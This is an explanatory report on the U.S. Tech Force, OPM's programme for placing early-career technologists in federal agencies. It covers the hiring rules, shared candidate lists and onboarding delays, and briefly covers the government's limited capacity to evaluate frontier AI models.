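# Hiring Technical Staff for Government AI and Cyber Oversight: the U.S. Tech Force, Onboarding Delays and Evaluation Capacity

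## Why governments need their own technical staff, and how federal hiring works

The U.S. Tech Force is a federal programme that places technologists such as software engineers and data scientists, most of them early in their careers, in government agencies for two-year terms. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the U.S. government's human resources agency, launched it in December 2025 with a goal of 1,000 people for the first cohort. About ten were at work after five months and, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), about 500 after eleven months. Kupor, OPM's director, gave the second figure at a conference on 17 November 2026 and said the programme was "going really well". An OPM spokesperson said the programme would still reach its goal.

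Officials give three different headcounts. An agency has *selected* someone once it has picked them, *hired* them once they have accepted an offer, and *onboarded* them once they have started work. In May 2026 Kevin Hennecken, who runs Tech Force, said it had hired about 200 people but onboarded only about ten, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. OPM had originally wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March, as Federal News Network reported at the launch in *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative*.

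Governments can buy the skills for some of this work elsewhere, but not for all of it, so a slow start for one recruiting programme is more than a minor administrative matter.

### What the staff are for

Most government technologists build and run the government's own systems, such as those for tax processing, benefits, passports and disease surveillance. Agencies buy much of this work from contractors. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* reports that Kupor told a conference in June 2026 that the government spends about $750 billion a year on contractors of all kinds and about $300 billion on full-time employees. He also said that it has outsourced technical work it ought to do itself. Even an agency that buys nearly everything needs a few people who can tell whether the product works, and projects can stall when they leave. Nextgov/FCW's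 *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) linked the 2025 departures to a stalled overhaul of a public health system that tracks tuberculosis, slower modernisation of the tax authority's systems, and a risk of operational failure in a health benefits programme for postal workers.

Other technologists defend networks by looking for intruders, closing security holes and helping agencies recover from attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, has also gone through deep staff cuts. Private firms sell much of this work, but someone with government authority has to decide when to take a department's system offline, and may need to read classified intelligence about the attacker.

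The newest job for government technical staff is evaluating and overseeing the companies that develop advanced AI. Staff test frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at the time) for dangerous capabilities and judge whether developers' safety claims are justified. In the United States this work falls to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

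The government cannot simply buy the technical judgment it needs from the AI industry. When it buys a payroll system, it soon learns whether the system works, but it has no such easy check on a developer's claim that its own model is safe to release. The developer gains from a favourable answer and knows far more about the model than the government does. Governments use independent testers for part of the work, but officials still have to choose what to test and recognise a weak evaluation, which takes much the same expertise as running one.

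Federal ethics law applies similar reasoning to individuals. A criminal conflict-of-interest statute bars Tech Force fellows from working on matters that directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026). The rule matters because companies can nominate their own employees for the programme, and OPM lists OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google Public Sector among its partners. An engineer on leave from OpenAI could rebuild a housing database but could hardly test OpenAI's next model.

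The Tech Force leans towards building and running systems. In early 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* observed that the program's published materials focused more on modernising old systems than on evaluating frontier models, and argued that adding evaluation work would help attract strong candidates. So even a full cohort of 1,000 would not by itself staff AI testing.

### From job notice to first day

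The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules for federal hiring, runs the government's jobs website and, for the Tech Force, recruits and screens candidates. It does not employ most of the people hired. The hiring agency (a department such as the Treasury, or a bureau inside one) chooses the person, makes the offer, pays the salary and assigns the work.

Most federal civilian jobs belong to the competitive service, in which agencies must fill posts through a competition open to all applicants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) counts about 1.2 million people in such posts as of September 2024 and traces the system to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which replaced hiring based on party loyalty and personal connections. That history helps explain why many steps in the process exist to let an agency show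 afterwards that it chose fairly.

Before posting a notice for an ordinary hire, an agency analyses the job, listing its duties and the skills they require. Since October 2025, a committee inside each agency must also approve filling each vacancy. The agency then posts the notice on USAJOBS, the government's jobs site. Regulations require the notice to include 18 items, including the grade, the salary and how the agency will rate applicants. The Merit Hiring Plan, which the White House and OPM issued in May 2025, added four essay questions for all but the lowest grades. One of them asks how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders.

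Human resources staff then assess whether each applicant is legally eligible, which usually means being an adult U.S. citizen, and then whether they are qualified. For years many agencies relied on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills, often on a five-point scale. *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, an article by a former White House budget office official for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, calls that method "effectively worthless" for finding technical talent. It says the Defense Department at first rejected a nationally recognised programmer whose résumé did not match OPM's classification keywords, while anyone who understood the system could rate themselves "expert" on every question. The Merit Hiring Plan barred agencies from ranking people on self-ratings and required at least one technical or alternative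 assessment in every competitive hire.

The agency then draws up a certificate, a list of the candidates whom the hiring manager may consider. Under the "rule of many", in force since late 2025, the agency sets a passing score and sends the manager those who clear it. Veterans' preference, the legal rule that gives eligible military veterans priority, applies at this point. In general, a manager may not pass over such a veteran for a non-veteran of equal standing without formal approval. Pete Waterman, who directs the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, complained in 2026 that the rule was hampering technical recruitment. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026) also reports replies from a chief executive who is a veteran, who said that many veterans could fill the job, and from a Treasury recruiter, who blamed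 weak training in human resources offices.

The manager interviews people from the certificate and selects one, and the agency sends that person a tentative offer. The agency waits until the candidate accepts before starting the background investigation, which checks that the person is fit for federal employment. If nothing disqualifying turns up, the agency makes the official offer and agrees on a start date with the candidate.

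Some posts also require a security clearance, which is formal permission to see classified information. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that an average new hire waits two to six months or more, depending on the level of clearance and on complications such as foreign business ties. An agency can shorten the wait with an interim clearance, which lets a person whose file raises no early concerns start work before the final decision. Agencies use interim clearances unevenly, and the institute suggests this may be because they overestimate the chance that the final clearance will be denied.

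A typical competitive hire takes about 100 days. The trade publication MeriTalk, citing OPM data, gives an average of 101 days for fiscal year 2024. FAS's *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the same total into 55 days from the manager's request to the accepted offer and 46 more to the first day, so nearly half the wait comes after the candidate accepts. The average may be falling. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, put it at 87 days in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post that accompanied new guidance in August 2026. The official target is 80 days.

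### Faster routes

Congress and OPM have created several ways around the full procedure. One is direct-hire authority, which OPM can grant where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. An agency using it must still advertise the job and cannot skip the background investigation, but it may appoint any qualified applicant without ranking the field or applying veterans' preference. According to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, this authority has covered information security specialists since 2003 and AI-related posts in the middle and upper grades since the end of 2023.

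Tech Force fellows are hired under Schedule A, a list of positions outside the competitive service, such as lawyers and chaplains, for which OPM has decided that ordinary examining is not practicable. The Tech Force relies on paragraph (r), which covers fellowships and similar programmes, including exchanges with industry, and caps appointments at four years, according to eCFR's *Part 213—Excepted Service* (2026). Schedule A frees an agency from the competitive service's public-notice rules, but veterans' preference still applies to the Tech Force. The Commerce Department's instructions apply the preference to fellows after a technical test, a résumé review and interviews. An agency cannot combine Schedule A with direct-hire authority, which exists only within the competitive service.

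Agencies can also share the work of screening through shared certificates, which are lists of vetted candidates that several agencies can hire from without repeating the competition. A 2016 law made this possible, as FedScoop explained in *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*, and OPM now wants it to become the normal method. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) sets a target for fiscal year 2027 of at least 60% of outside competitive hires from shared certificates. Shared certificates reduce the work only partly, because each agency still handles its own interviews, offers and paperwork.

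The first Tech Force hiring round shows that a quicker legal route can save little time. Applications closed on 2 February 2026, and the first fellows started in about May. That gap of roughly three months is close to the average for ordinary federal hiring, which is measured from an earlier point, the manager's request to hire.

### The size of the gap

The Tech Force is recruiting into a workforce that has just shrunk sharply. Nearly 20,000 federal IT workers left between January 2025 and June 2026, a net loss of about 16,700 after new arrivals, according to Federal News Network. An earlier Nextgov/FCW count, which covered somewhat more occupations, including data science and telecommunications, found a net loss of 17,228 in 2025 alone. The 500 fellows now at work equal about 3% of the 16,700 net loss, and a full cohort would equal about 6%.

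The reductions were deliberate. President Trump froze most civilian hiring on his first day in office, and a February 2025 order told agencies to plan for no more than one new hire for every four departures. Its stated aim was to shrink the workforce through efficiency and attrition. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists the other means: incentives to resign or retire, layoffs, and the dismissal of employees still in their probationary period. Layoffs account for few of the technical departures. MeriTalk reports that 435 IT and telecommunications staff were laid off in 2025, while 8,910 took the government's deferred resignation offer.

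Whether those resignations were voluntary is disputed. The administration counts 92% of all departures in 2025 as voluntary. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that promotes good government, calls them a "forced exodus", according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. The email that first made the offer warned employees that "we cannot give you full assurance regarding the certainty of your position". That warning makes it hard to call the choice free, and many of those who accepted say they did so because they expected to lose their jobs anyway.

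Officials defend the cuts on several grounds. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, conceded "quite a bit of disruption" but said that disruption is not bad in itself and that no major system failures had followed. Kupor says, correctly, that shortages of technical skill long predate this administration; the Obama and Biden administrations both set up programmes to bring technologists in for short terms. Kupor also argues that the government has treated long service as a substitute for ability, and that it should hire on tested skill and stop promising people lifelong careers.

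Critics say the government is now refilling posts it emptied. In March 2025 it closed 18F, an in-house team that built digital services for other agencies, and turned the U.S. Digital Service, which had pioneered short tours for private-sector engineers, into the U.S. DOGE Service. By the end of that year it was advertising two-year tours for engineers. Kupor replies that Tech Force is larger and that its fellows are full-time employees of the agencies they serve, whereas the U.S. Digital Service brought people in project by project. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that the government had to close or convert the earlier teams first.

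Kupor pitches the Tech Force partly as a remedy for a workforce in which only about 7% of employees are under 30. But that share fell during the year of the administration's cuts, from 8.9% to 7.9% by Stier's slightly different count. Dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly recent arrivals, would tend to lower the share. Kupor's guidance for fiscal year 2027 now asks agencies to make a third of their outside hires early-career.

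The case for replacing long-serving staff with tested newcomers depends on the newcomers arriving, and OPM has to manage that with far fewer people. Its headcount fell by 1,052, or 35%, between December 2024 and March 2026, according to a GAO audit reported by MeriTalk. More than half of those who left had at least 11 years of service.

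## How the U.S. Tech Force finds and selects recruits

OPM announced the Tech Force on 15 December 2025 and sent agency heads a memo about it the same day, *Building the AI Workforce of the Future*. The memo also introduced several smaller programs, including fellowships in project management and data science and a volunteer "Semester of Service" for students. OPM (2025) gave agencies one week to name a contact for each program.

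OPM planned for about 1,000 fellows a year, with most large agencies taking around 30 to 40 each, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Is Building a 'U.S. Tech Force' of 1,000+ Early Career Workers*. The cohort is late by both OPM's end-of-March target and its slower timetable, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as a pilot group starting in the spring and a full cohort by September.

### Who applied

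At launch, OPM wanted software engineers, data scientists and technical project managers. Applicants needed no degree or minimum work experience, Fortune (2025) reported. The programme is for people early in their careers, which Kupor takes to mean fewer than five to seven years of work, according to FedScoop's *Trump's Tech Force treads familiar ground for former government tech leaders*.

More than 25,000 people had registered by 23 December, according to a post by Kupor that appears in IBTimes UK's *What is Donald Trump's AI 'Tech Force'?*. GovCIO Media & Research's *OPM Extends Tech Force Deadline as Program Tests New Federal Hiring* (2026) reported that the number had passed 35,000 by mid-January and that OPM, citing "tremendous interest", moved the application deadline from 16 January to 2 February.

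Registering took little effort, and OPM then emailed registrants the job announcements. Far fewer people applied. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*, gives a running total of more than 10,000 applications. Officials tended to quote the number of registrations instead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, cited it to a House subcommittee in January as a sign of public enthusiasm, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios touts ‘incredible’ interest in Tech Force*.

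### One screening for many employers

OPM advertises the programme and tests applicants, while agencies do the hiring and pay recruits from their own budgets. Tech Force teams report directly to the agency head or someone the head designates.

Shared certificates connect OPM's half of the work to the agencies' half:

1. OPM posts one announcement for each role, and a candidate applies once.
2. The candidate takes a technical test run by an outside organisation. Reviewers then read the résumé and hold a technical interview. An Energy Department official described a panel from several agencies that decides who is qualified.
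3. OPM puts the qualified candidates on a certificate and circulates it.
4. An agency that wants to hire asks for access to the list and names an official to read the files and choose whom to interview.
5. The agency holds its own interviews and makes a tentative offer to the person it selects.

By mid-April 2026 OPM had sent out three certificates, FedScoop reported. One listed 353 software engineers, another listed 201 data scientists, and the latest listed 163 product managers and some engineers and data scientists who were not on the earlier lists, for a total of 717 people. By 2 June the pool had grown to 911, with 431 software engineers, 209 data analysts and 271 project managers, according to Kupor's memo to agency heads, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026). If they all came from the 10,000 or more applications, OPM passed fewer than one applicant in ten.

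All 911 were candidates for jobs in the Washington area at GS-14, the second-highest of the 15 grades on the main federal pay scale. An agency that needs a junior technician in Houston has to use another list. OPM also had a list of 369 IT specialists at lower grades in ten cities.

Several agencies can pursue the same person. In April Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, wrote that he had "already recruited over 100 people" from a pool of about 700, though it was unclear whether he meant offers or people who had started work. The Institute for Law & AI had warned that smaller or less well-known agencies could lose out when agencies compete for recruits. It suggested that OPM consider a system like the one for American medical graduates, in which a central body matches graduates with hospitals based on both sides' stated preferences. OPM has left agencies to choose recruits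 for themselves.

### Which law governs the hires

Agencies appoint Tech Force fellows under Schedule A. Some accounts of the programme instead cite the Competitive Service Act, a 2016 law on sharing certificates (lists of eligible candidates) between agencies. The programme shares names in the same way, but Congress wrote the law for ordinary competitive jobs, which Tech Force posts are not.

Agencies normally have to give priority to laid-off federal employees who apply for posts they are qualified to fill. That rule does not cover the Tech Force because of the type of hiring authority it uses, Kupor explained in Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). An engineer who lost a job at another agency in the 2025 cuts therefore gets no priority over a recent graduate. Kupor added that OPM had to clear up "confusion" among agencies' human resources staff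 about which of the usual rules still applied.

### The cybersecurity role and the offshoots

OPM added a cybersecurity specialist role in April 2026. Kupor said agencies had asked for it, and an OPM spokesperson said the recruits would count towards the first cohort, according to Alms in *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force*. OPM said it would also draw on CyberCorps, a scholarship programme that pays for students' cybersecurity degrees in return for government service. Kupor's June memo still listed no Tech Force certificate for cybersecurity, but it did list 549 CyberCorps candidates, whom agencies can hire without competition.

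The programme has also begun to recruit separately for individual departments. NASA Force, which recruits only for the space agency, opened in March. The Pentagon followed at the end of June with War Force. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes it as part of the larger programme. War Force seeks young recruits for two-year terms to help put AI into use (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). On 17 November, Kupor said that more departments would get their own tracks (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*).

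These tracks fit poorly with the original idea of a single pool. A department that recruits under its own name can describe its own work and probably has more confidence in the candidates it gets. But the space agency and the military need little help attracting engineers, and if they recruit separately, the common pool that less glamorous agencies depend on may become less attractive to candidates.

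### What the partner companies do

The number of partner companies rose from about 20 at the launch to 37 in June 2026, when Cisco, Scale AI, Wiz and six others joined, according to MeriTalk. The companies provide training and mentors, take part in a job fair and agree to consider former fellows for jobs. Jacobs reports that they will also give fellows free access to their certification courses, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Karp of Palantir are due to speak to the first cohort. The NobleReach Foundation, a non-profit that had already placed 50 recent graduates in eight federal agencies through its own programme, helps with recruitment.

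The companies also nominate experienced engineering managers, who take leave from their jobs to lead teams of fellows. Jacobs puts the expected number at about 100. In May 2026, Tech Force's director said roughly 15 were in the pipeline. The first had just started at OPM by mid-June, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*.

Many of these companies sell to the agencies that fellows will join, so critics worry about conflicts of interest. Kupor responds that most fellows will not make large purchasing decisions. That is probably true of junior engineers, but a company can still gain from training them, since people who have learned one firm's tools have a reason to keep using them.

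### What fellows work on

Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent* lists the projects the Tech Force advertises as AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. Egypt Independent reported that early examples included building AI into drones and other weapons at the Defense Department and creating a platform at the tax agency for "Trump Accounts", a new type of savings account for children. The housing department wants fellows for modernisation work across the department. Kupor plans to use some fellows at OPM to look for fraud in the health insurance programme for federal employees.

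Evaluating AI models is not on the list. OPM presented the programme as a way to speed up the government's use of AI and help the country win a technological race, and testing private developers' models does not fit easily under either aim. But no rule excludes it. Agencies choose their fellows' assignments, and the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, takes part in the Tech Force. Commerce could therefore assign a fellow to test frontier models, as long as the fellow had no financial stake in the developer.

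The selection process would give Commerce limited help in choosing that person. OPM tests candidates as software engineers, data analysts, project managers or cybersecurity specialists. A testing team can use software engineers to build the systems that run its experiments, but it also needs people who can design a test for dangerous capabilities and recognise when a model has done badly for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Commerce could not identify those people from a Tech Force certificate.

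The Institute for Law & AI points out that the government also needs evaluation for its own use of AI, because testing makes the systems that agencies adopt more secure. On this view, a programme that helps agencies adopt AI quickly increases the amount of testing needed. Meanwhile, the administration has cut staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency where the government first set up its AI testing centre. At the January hearing, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, said the institute had fired more than 400 employees. Kratsios called the cuts and the Tech Force "separate issues" and said he could not speak for the Commerce Secretary.

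### How it compares with earlier programmes

The Tech Force is much larger than the programmes that came before it, at least on paper.

| Programme | Whom it recruits | Size | How recruits reach agencies | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Digital Service, now the U.S. DOGE Service | Mostly experienced technologists | 70 to 75 staff in December 2025 | A central team sends them to agencies project by project | FedScoop |
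| U.S. Digital Corps | Early-career technologists | 70 fellows in 2024 | One agency employs them and lends them to others | Institute for Law & AI |
| AI talent surge, 2023–24 | AI specialists and supporting staff | About 250 hires in a year | Agencies hire them, some through existing tech programmes | Institute for Law & AI |
| Presidential Management Fellows, closed in 2025 | Early-career staff in many fields | 825 finalists in 2024 | OPM picks finalists and agencies hire from among them | Institute for Law & AI |
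| U.S. Tech Force | Mostly early-career technologists | Goal of 1,000; about 500 at work in November 2026 | OPM tests candidates and agencies hire from its lists | FedScoop |

18F, the other well-known team, also built open-source software for agencies. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, closed it after Elon Musk posted that it had been "deleted", according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025).

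The Biden administration's AI talent surge aimed to bring AI expertise into government quickly. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, a progress report, stated that agencies had hired more than 150 people and expected 94 more through programmes such as the Digital Corps. OPM (2024) supported the effort with direct-hire authority and temporary appointments under Schedule A, so the Tech Force's legal route for hiring is not new.

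Of these programmes, the Presidential Management Fellows is structured most like the Tech Force. OPM screened the candidates, and agencies then chose whom to hire, if anyone. Over the programme's last ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. The Institute for Law & AI gives two likely reasons. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and hiring took so long that some finalists probably found other work.

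It is too early to calculate the same rate for the Tech Force. The 500 people at work in November equal about 55% of the 911 on the June lists, but OPM has been hiring on a rolling basis and the lists may have changed substantially since. The Digital Corps avoided the problem by employing fellows centrally and matching them with agencies, considering the preferences of both, which is easier with 70 people than with 1,000.

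The Digital Corps announced no new cohort in 2025 because of the hiring freeze, according to a spokesperson cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026), and by May 2026 it had still not brought in a class under the current administration. In July it graduated its largest class so far (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). For now, the Tech Force is replacing the older programme more than adding to it.

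Former government technologists object most to the emphasis on youth. A former U.S. Digital Service recruiter told FedScoop that the unit looked for people with at least ten years' experience. Amy Paris, a former product manager there, said that mostly senior engineers built Direct File, the government's free online tax-filing service, and that recruits with only a couple of years in industry were less likely to succeed. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy, worried in Defense One that the programme might bring in people who neither understand nor respect the legal limits on public work.

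Kupor disagrees, arguing that strong engineers can learn how government works and that a 22-year-old who performs at the level of a senior official should be paid like one. The two sides differ on what makes government software hard to build. Kupor's plan is reasonable if the main obstacle is a lack of modern programming skill, but experience matters more if it is old systems, complicated law and the need to persuade other offices. Direct File is some evidence for the second view, though it is only one project. The Tech Force was supposed to bring in managers from industry to make up for recruits' inexperience, but few have arrived, and they will be new to government too.

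Critics also think the programme concentrates too heavily on engineers. A former Biden White House official told FedScoop that the government also needs user researchers, content designers and ethics specialists. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the U.S. Digital Service, was more positive, and said the focus on engineering would attract people who would not otherwise have considered public service. In FedScoop's *How to make Tech Force work*, a former AI engineer at the Department of Homeland Security argued that the programme would be another round of "innovation theater" unless agencies gave fellows real products to finish.

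### The argument over pooled hiring

Kupor has called the Tech Force an experiment in centralised hiring, and he wants agencies to fill many ordinary jobs the same way. In a typical year the government handles more than 22 million applications and hires over 350,000 people, according to FAS, and much of that work is duplicated when every agency advertises and tests separately. Pooled hiring also suits technical jobs because writing and marking a good programming test takes skilled engineers' time, and many agencies have few engineers to spare. It also lets applicants apply once instead of searching through dozens of notices.

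The best numbers on shared certificates come from the health department, which used them to hire 11,922 people between 2020 and 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Trustworthy AI in the workforce* (2024). The annual total rose by a third over that period. These are the department's own figures, in a publication sponsored by two technology companies, and they cover only sharing within the department. Sharing between departments is harder. During the Biden administration's infrastructure programme, OPM worked with seven agencies to hire roughly 5,000 people, and the Agriculture Department hired 39 human resources specialists from a single list. But FAS, whose article draws on a former budget official's experience of that effort, also describes agencies that duplicated each other's work and candidates whose time on a list expired before they got an offer.

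The same article traces many of these failures to mistrust. OPM's guidance requires an agency hiring from another agency's certificate to check that the original screening suits its own job. Some agencies turned this check into a second or third round of screening, which took more work than running their own competition. Many managers never learned that a suitable certificate existed, because the software they use to start a hire did not alert them.

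The Tech Force screens candidates better than many earlier attempts did. It tests technical skill directly, and people from several agencies help judge the candidates. The housing department's chief information officer, Eric Sidle, praised the process and called the candidates impressive. Corcos called them probably "the strongest pool of technical talent ever assembled in government", but he is hardly neutral, since he came to the Treasury from DOGE and is helping to coordinate the programme. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience and skills usual at GS-14. Both judgments may be partly right, because a programming test does not measure most of what a senior official does.

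Each agency still interviews and makes offers on its own schedule, so FAS recommends that agencies hold interviews on the same days and let managers make offers within 48 hours. It also recommends that OPM require agencies to commit funded posts before it opens a competition. Budget limits have reduced hiring at the Energy Department, whose technology office wanted ten developers but was looking for only two people, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. The office had more than 100 applicants for one post and around 175 for the other.

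The former official also thinks the Tech Force owes part of its early success to the personal attention of OPM's director. If so, the 500 people now at work are good evidence that agencies will hire from a shared list when a senior official keeps asking them to. They are weaker evidence that OPM can fill 60% of outside competitive hires this way, as it plans to, because nobody that senior can follow every vacancy for an accountant or contract specialist.

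In January Kupor expected a shortage of candidates. "I'm not worried about filling demand," he said, adding that the tax agency would take 1,000 people if he could find them. By June vetted candidates were waiting for agencies to hire them. Kupor told agency heads in a memo that 3,529 vetted people were available, including the 911 in the Tech Force pools, and asked each agency to set its own targets for interviews and offers. He also asked them to work with OPM on the causes of delay, which included a lack of interviewers, unconfirmed funding, and slow security checks and onboarding.

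## From selection to first day at work: why onboarding lags

In the spring of 2026 the Tech Force had hundreds of vetted candidates but almost nobody at work. By mid-April OPM had sent agencies the names of 717 people on its shared certificates. Kupor told FedScoop that some offers had gone out, but he was not sure whether anyone had started. WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026) reported that the first fellow began in early May. Nextgov/FCW reported that OPM had hired that fellow, who had graduated from college the year before, for its own staff.

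### The counts and the forecasts

| Date in 2026 | On OPM's lists | Hired | At work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 717 | Some offers made | None confirmed | FedScoop |
| Early May | – | – | 1 | WTOP |
| 27 May | – | 180 to 200 | About 10 | Nextgov/FCW |
| 2 June | 911 | – | – | Kupor |
| 11 June | – | – | About 60 | FedScoop |
| 17 November | – | – | About 500 | FedScoop |

On 27 May Kevin Hennecken, the programme's director, expected more than 100 people to be at work in June and 300 to 500 by the end of summer, according to FedScoop. The programme probably met or nearly met the June forecast. About 60 people had started by 11 June, and at the pace of the previous two weeks, another 40 would have started in less than two weeks. If the pace was steady from May to November, about 340 people were at work in late September, near the low end of the summer forecast. Nextgov/FCW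 reported the same range as a goal for people hired, which is easier to meet than a goal for people at work.

OPM first planned for 1,000 hires by the end of March, but it could not have met that date even if agencies had hired faster. Applications closed on 2 February and OPM began circulating candidates around April, so the deadline had passed or was about to pass by the time most agencies had anyone to choose from.

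### How long a recruit waits

The average wait in a queue equals the number of people in it divided by the number who leave it each month, a result that queueing theorists call Little's law. On 27 May the programme had hired 180 to 200 people, of whom about 10 had started. Taking the middle of that range, 180 people were waiting. Over the next 15 days about 50 people started, which is a rate of 100 a month:

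180 people waiting ÷ 100 starts a month = 1.8 months

A recruit who accepted an offer in late May could therefore expect to wait about 55 days. The Federation of American Scientists puts the wait between accepting and starting at about 46 days for an ordinary competitive hire, so the Tech Force's special legal route had not shortened this part of the process. The 55-day estimate depends on the exact dates of the May and June counts. Treating them as a month apart would give 50 starts a month and a wait of 3.6 months.

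The counts are also rounded. If 40 or 60 people started in those 15 days instead of 50, the wait would be about 2.3 or 1.5 months. The estimate assumes the pace held and everyone in the queue eventually started, though some recruits probably gave up and took other jobs. The first people to start were probably the easiest cases, such as those whose posts needed no clearance, and others may have waited much longer. The estimate also leaves out the weeks between OPM approving a candidate and an agency making an offer.

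About 490 people started between 27 May and 17 November, or 86 a month. At that pace, another 500 would take 5.8 months, so the thousandth fellow would start around the middle of May 2027, more than a year after the original target. This estimate assumes that no early fellows leave. OPM must also keep finding qualified people, because its June lists had 911 candidates, too few to fill 1,000 posts even if agencies hired all of them.

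An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop in November, "Agencies are hungry for this talent and we are going to hit our goal," but did not name a date. To have 1,000 people at work by the end of December, agencies would have to bring in nearly 350 a month, four times their average of 86. The goal is plausible without a deadline, because 86 starts a month comes to about 1,030 a year, roughly the size of the cohort OPM planned. At that pace, however, the first fellows will be halfway through their two-year terms when the last of their cohort arrives.

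The government also loses recruits when hiring is slow. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, a group that helps bring technologists into government, told a conference in November that people take other jobs when the process drags on, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. She suggests that administrators ask whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. In the Tech Force's first round, even the first fellow started about three months after applications closed, and most of the others waited longer. Anastasoff said that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in public service through her organisation, so she sees the main difficulty as hiring interested people before they lose patience.

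### Choosing people and making offers

Agencies lose time before they make an offer. In late May, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was only beginning background checks on the people it had selected, because it had first overhauled its hiring process. "If I could, I'd hire 50 [to] 100 of them," its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, told FedScoop. He did not blame OPM for the delay, and said agencies' personnel offices were balancing the programme against other priorities.

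Sidle's account suggests that a manager who wants to hire an engineer may not control the offices that have to act. Managers can also struggle to get a list of candidates. FAS describes a "mother may I" system in which they must go through coordinators, passwords and approvals to see a shared certificate. In 2024 the White House budget office and OPM had to tell agencies to update managers' permissions in the software. Most managers hire few people in their careers, so they have little reason to learn a complicated procedure.

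The Tech Force procedure also passes through several people in each agency, and each handover can add delay. Under Kupor's June memo, agency leaders compare vacancies with the available lists, a human resources specialist requests access, a selecting official does the first review of candidates, and the hiring manager and the specialist together conduct the interviews and make the selection.

The agency's needs may change in the meantime. FAS found that during the Biden administration, some agencies that asked for pooled candidates hired slowly, or their circumstances changed before they hired anyone.

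Kupor also named "classification questions" as a source of delay. Classifying a job means assigning it an occupation and a pay grade based on a written description. Tech Force jobs are at GS-14, a grade that agencies normally reserve for people with much more experience, so some agencies probably need to write new descriptions to justify the grade. FAS found that agencies cannot always find suitable descriptions even for common jobs. Standard tests often do not exist for every grade, and the lack of them delayed a government-wide recruitment of environmental protection specialists. The Tech Force avoids the testing problem by recruiting fellows at a single grade.

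Once an agency has selected someone, its human resources office has to prepare the offer. Kupor told FedScoop in April that it takes time to get from selection to offer. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said at a conference in June that even if Hennecken brought her 300 people, human resources might still take a month to complete onboarding, according to FedScoop.

That month is more than half of the estimated 55-day wait. Unfamiliar rules account for some of it. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies were not used to hiring from central lists, and that he wanted "tighter alignment" between their personnel chiefs and senior political officials so that they could settle questions faster. Agencies also have fewer people to do the work. Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, who once worked on hiring reform at the White House budget office, told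 Government Executive that losing human resources staff in the administration's cuts was probably slowing federal hiring further. One of OPM's June lists had 321 candidates for human resources posts, but they were specialists in employee and labour relations, not recruiters.

### Who pays

Agencies pay their fellows out of their ordinary budgets. The Institute for Law & AI warned early in 2026 that, without dedicated funding from Congress, agencies would differ widely in how much they were able or willing to spend, and some might struggle to find money at short notice. OPM had announced the programme in December 2025, two and a half months into the fiscal year.

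Fellows earn between $150,000 and $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW, so 1,000 of them cost $150 million to $200 million a year before benefits. A department that takes 35 fellows spends roughly $5 million to $7 million a year. A large department can afford that, but an individual technology office may not have a vacant, approved and funded post for each fellow it wants, as the Energy Department showed when it sought two developers instead of ten.

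Kupor tried to fix this for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. In July he told agencies to reserve posts and payroll money for technology staff, and to name the posts they planned to fill from Tech Force lists. Agencies had to submit their plans by 30 September. But the reserved posts must fit within each agency's existing budget, so an agency that reserves one for a fellow generally has to spend less on something else.

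In the same memo, Kupor asked agencies to place new posts, including technology posts, outside the Washington area where the work allows. But the Tech Force lists he circulated in June covered only jobs in that area. According to FAS, certificate-sharing policies can prevent an agency from using a list for one location to fill a job in another. Unless OPM recruits for other cities, agencies will find it hard to follow both instructions.

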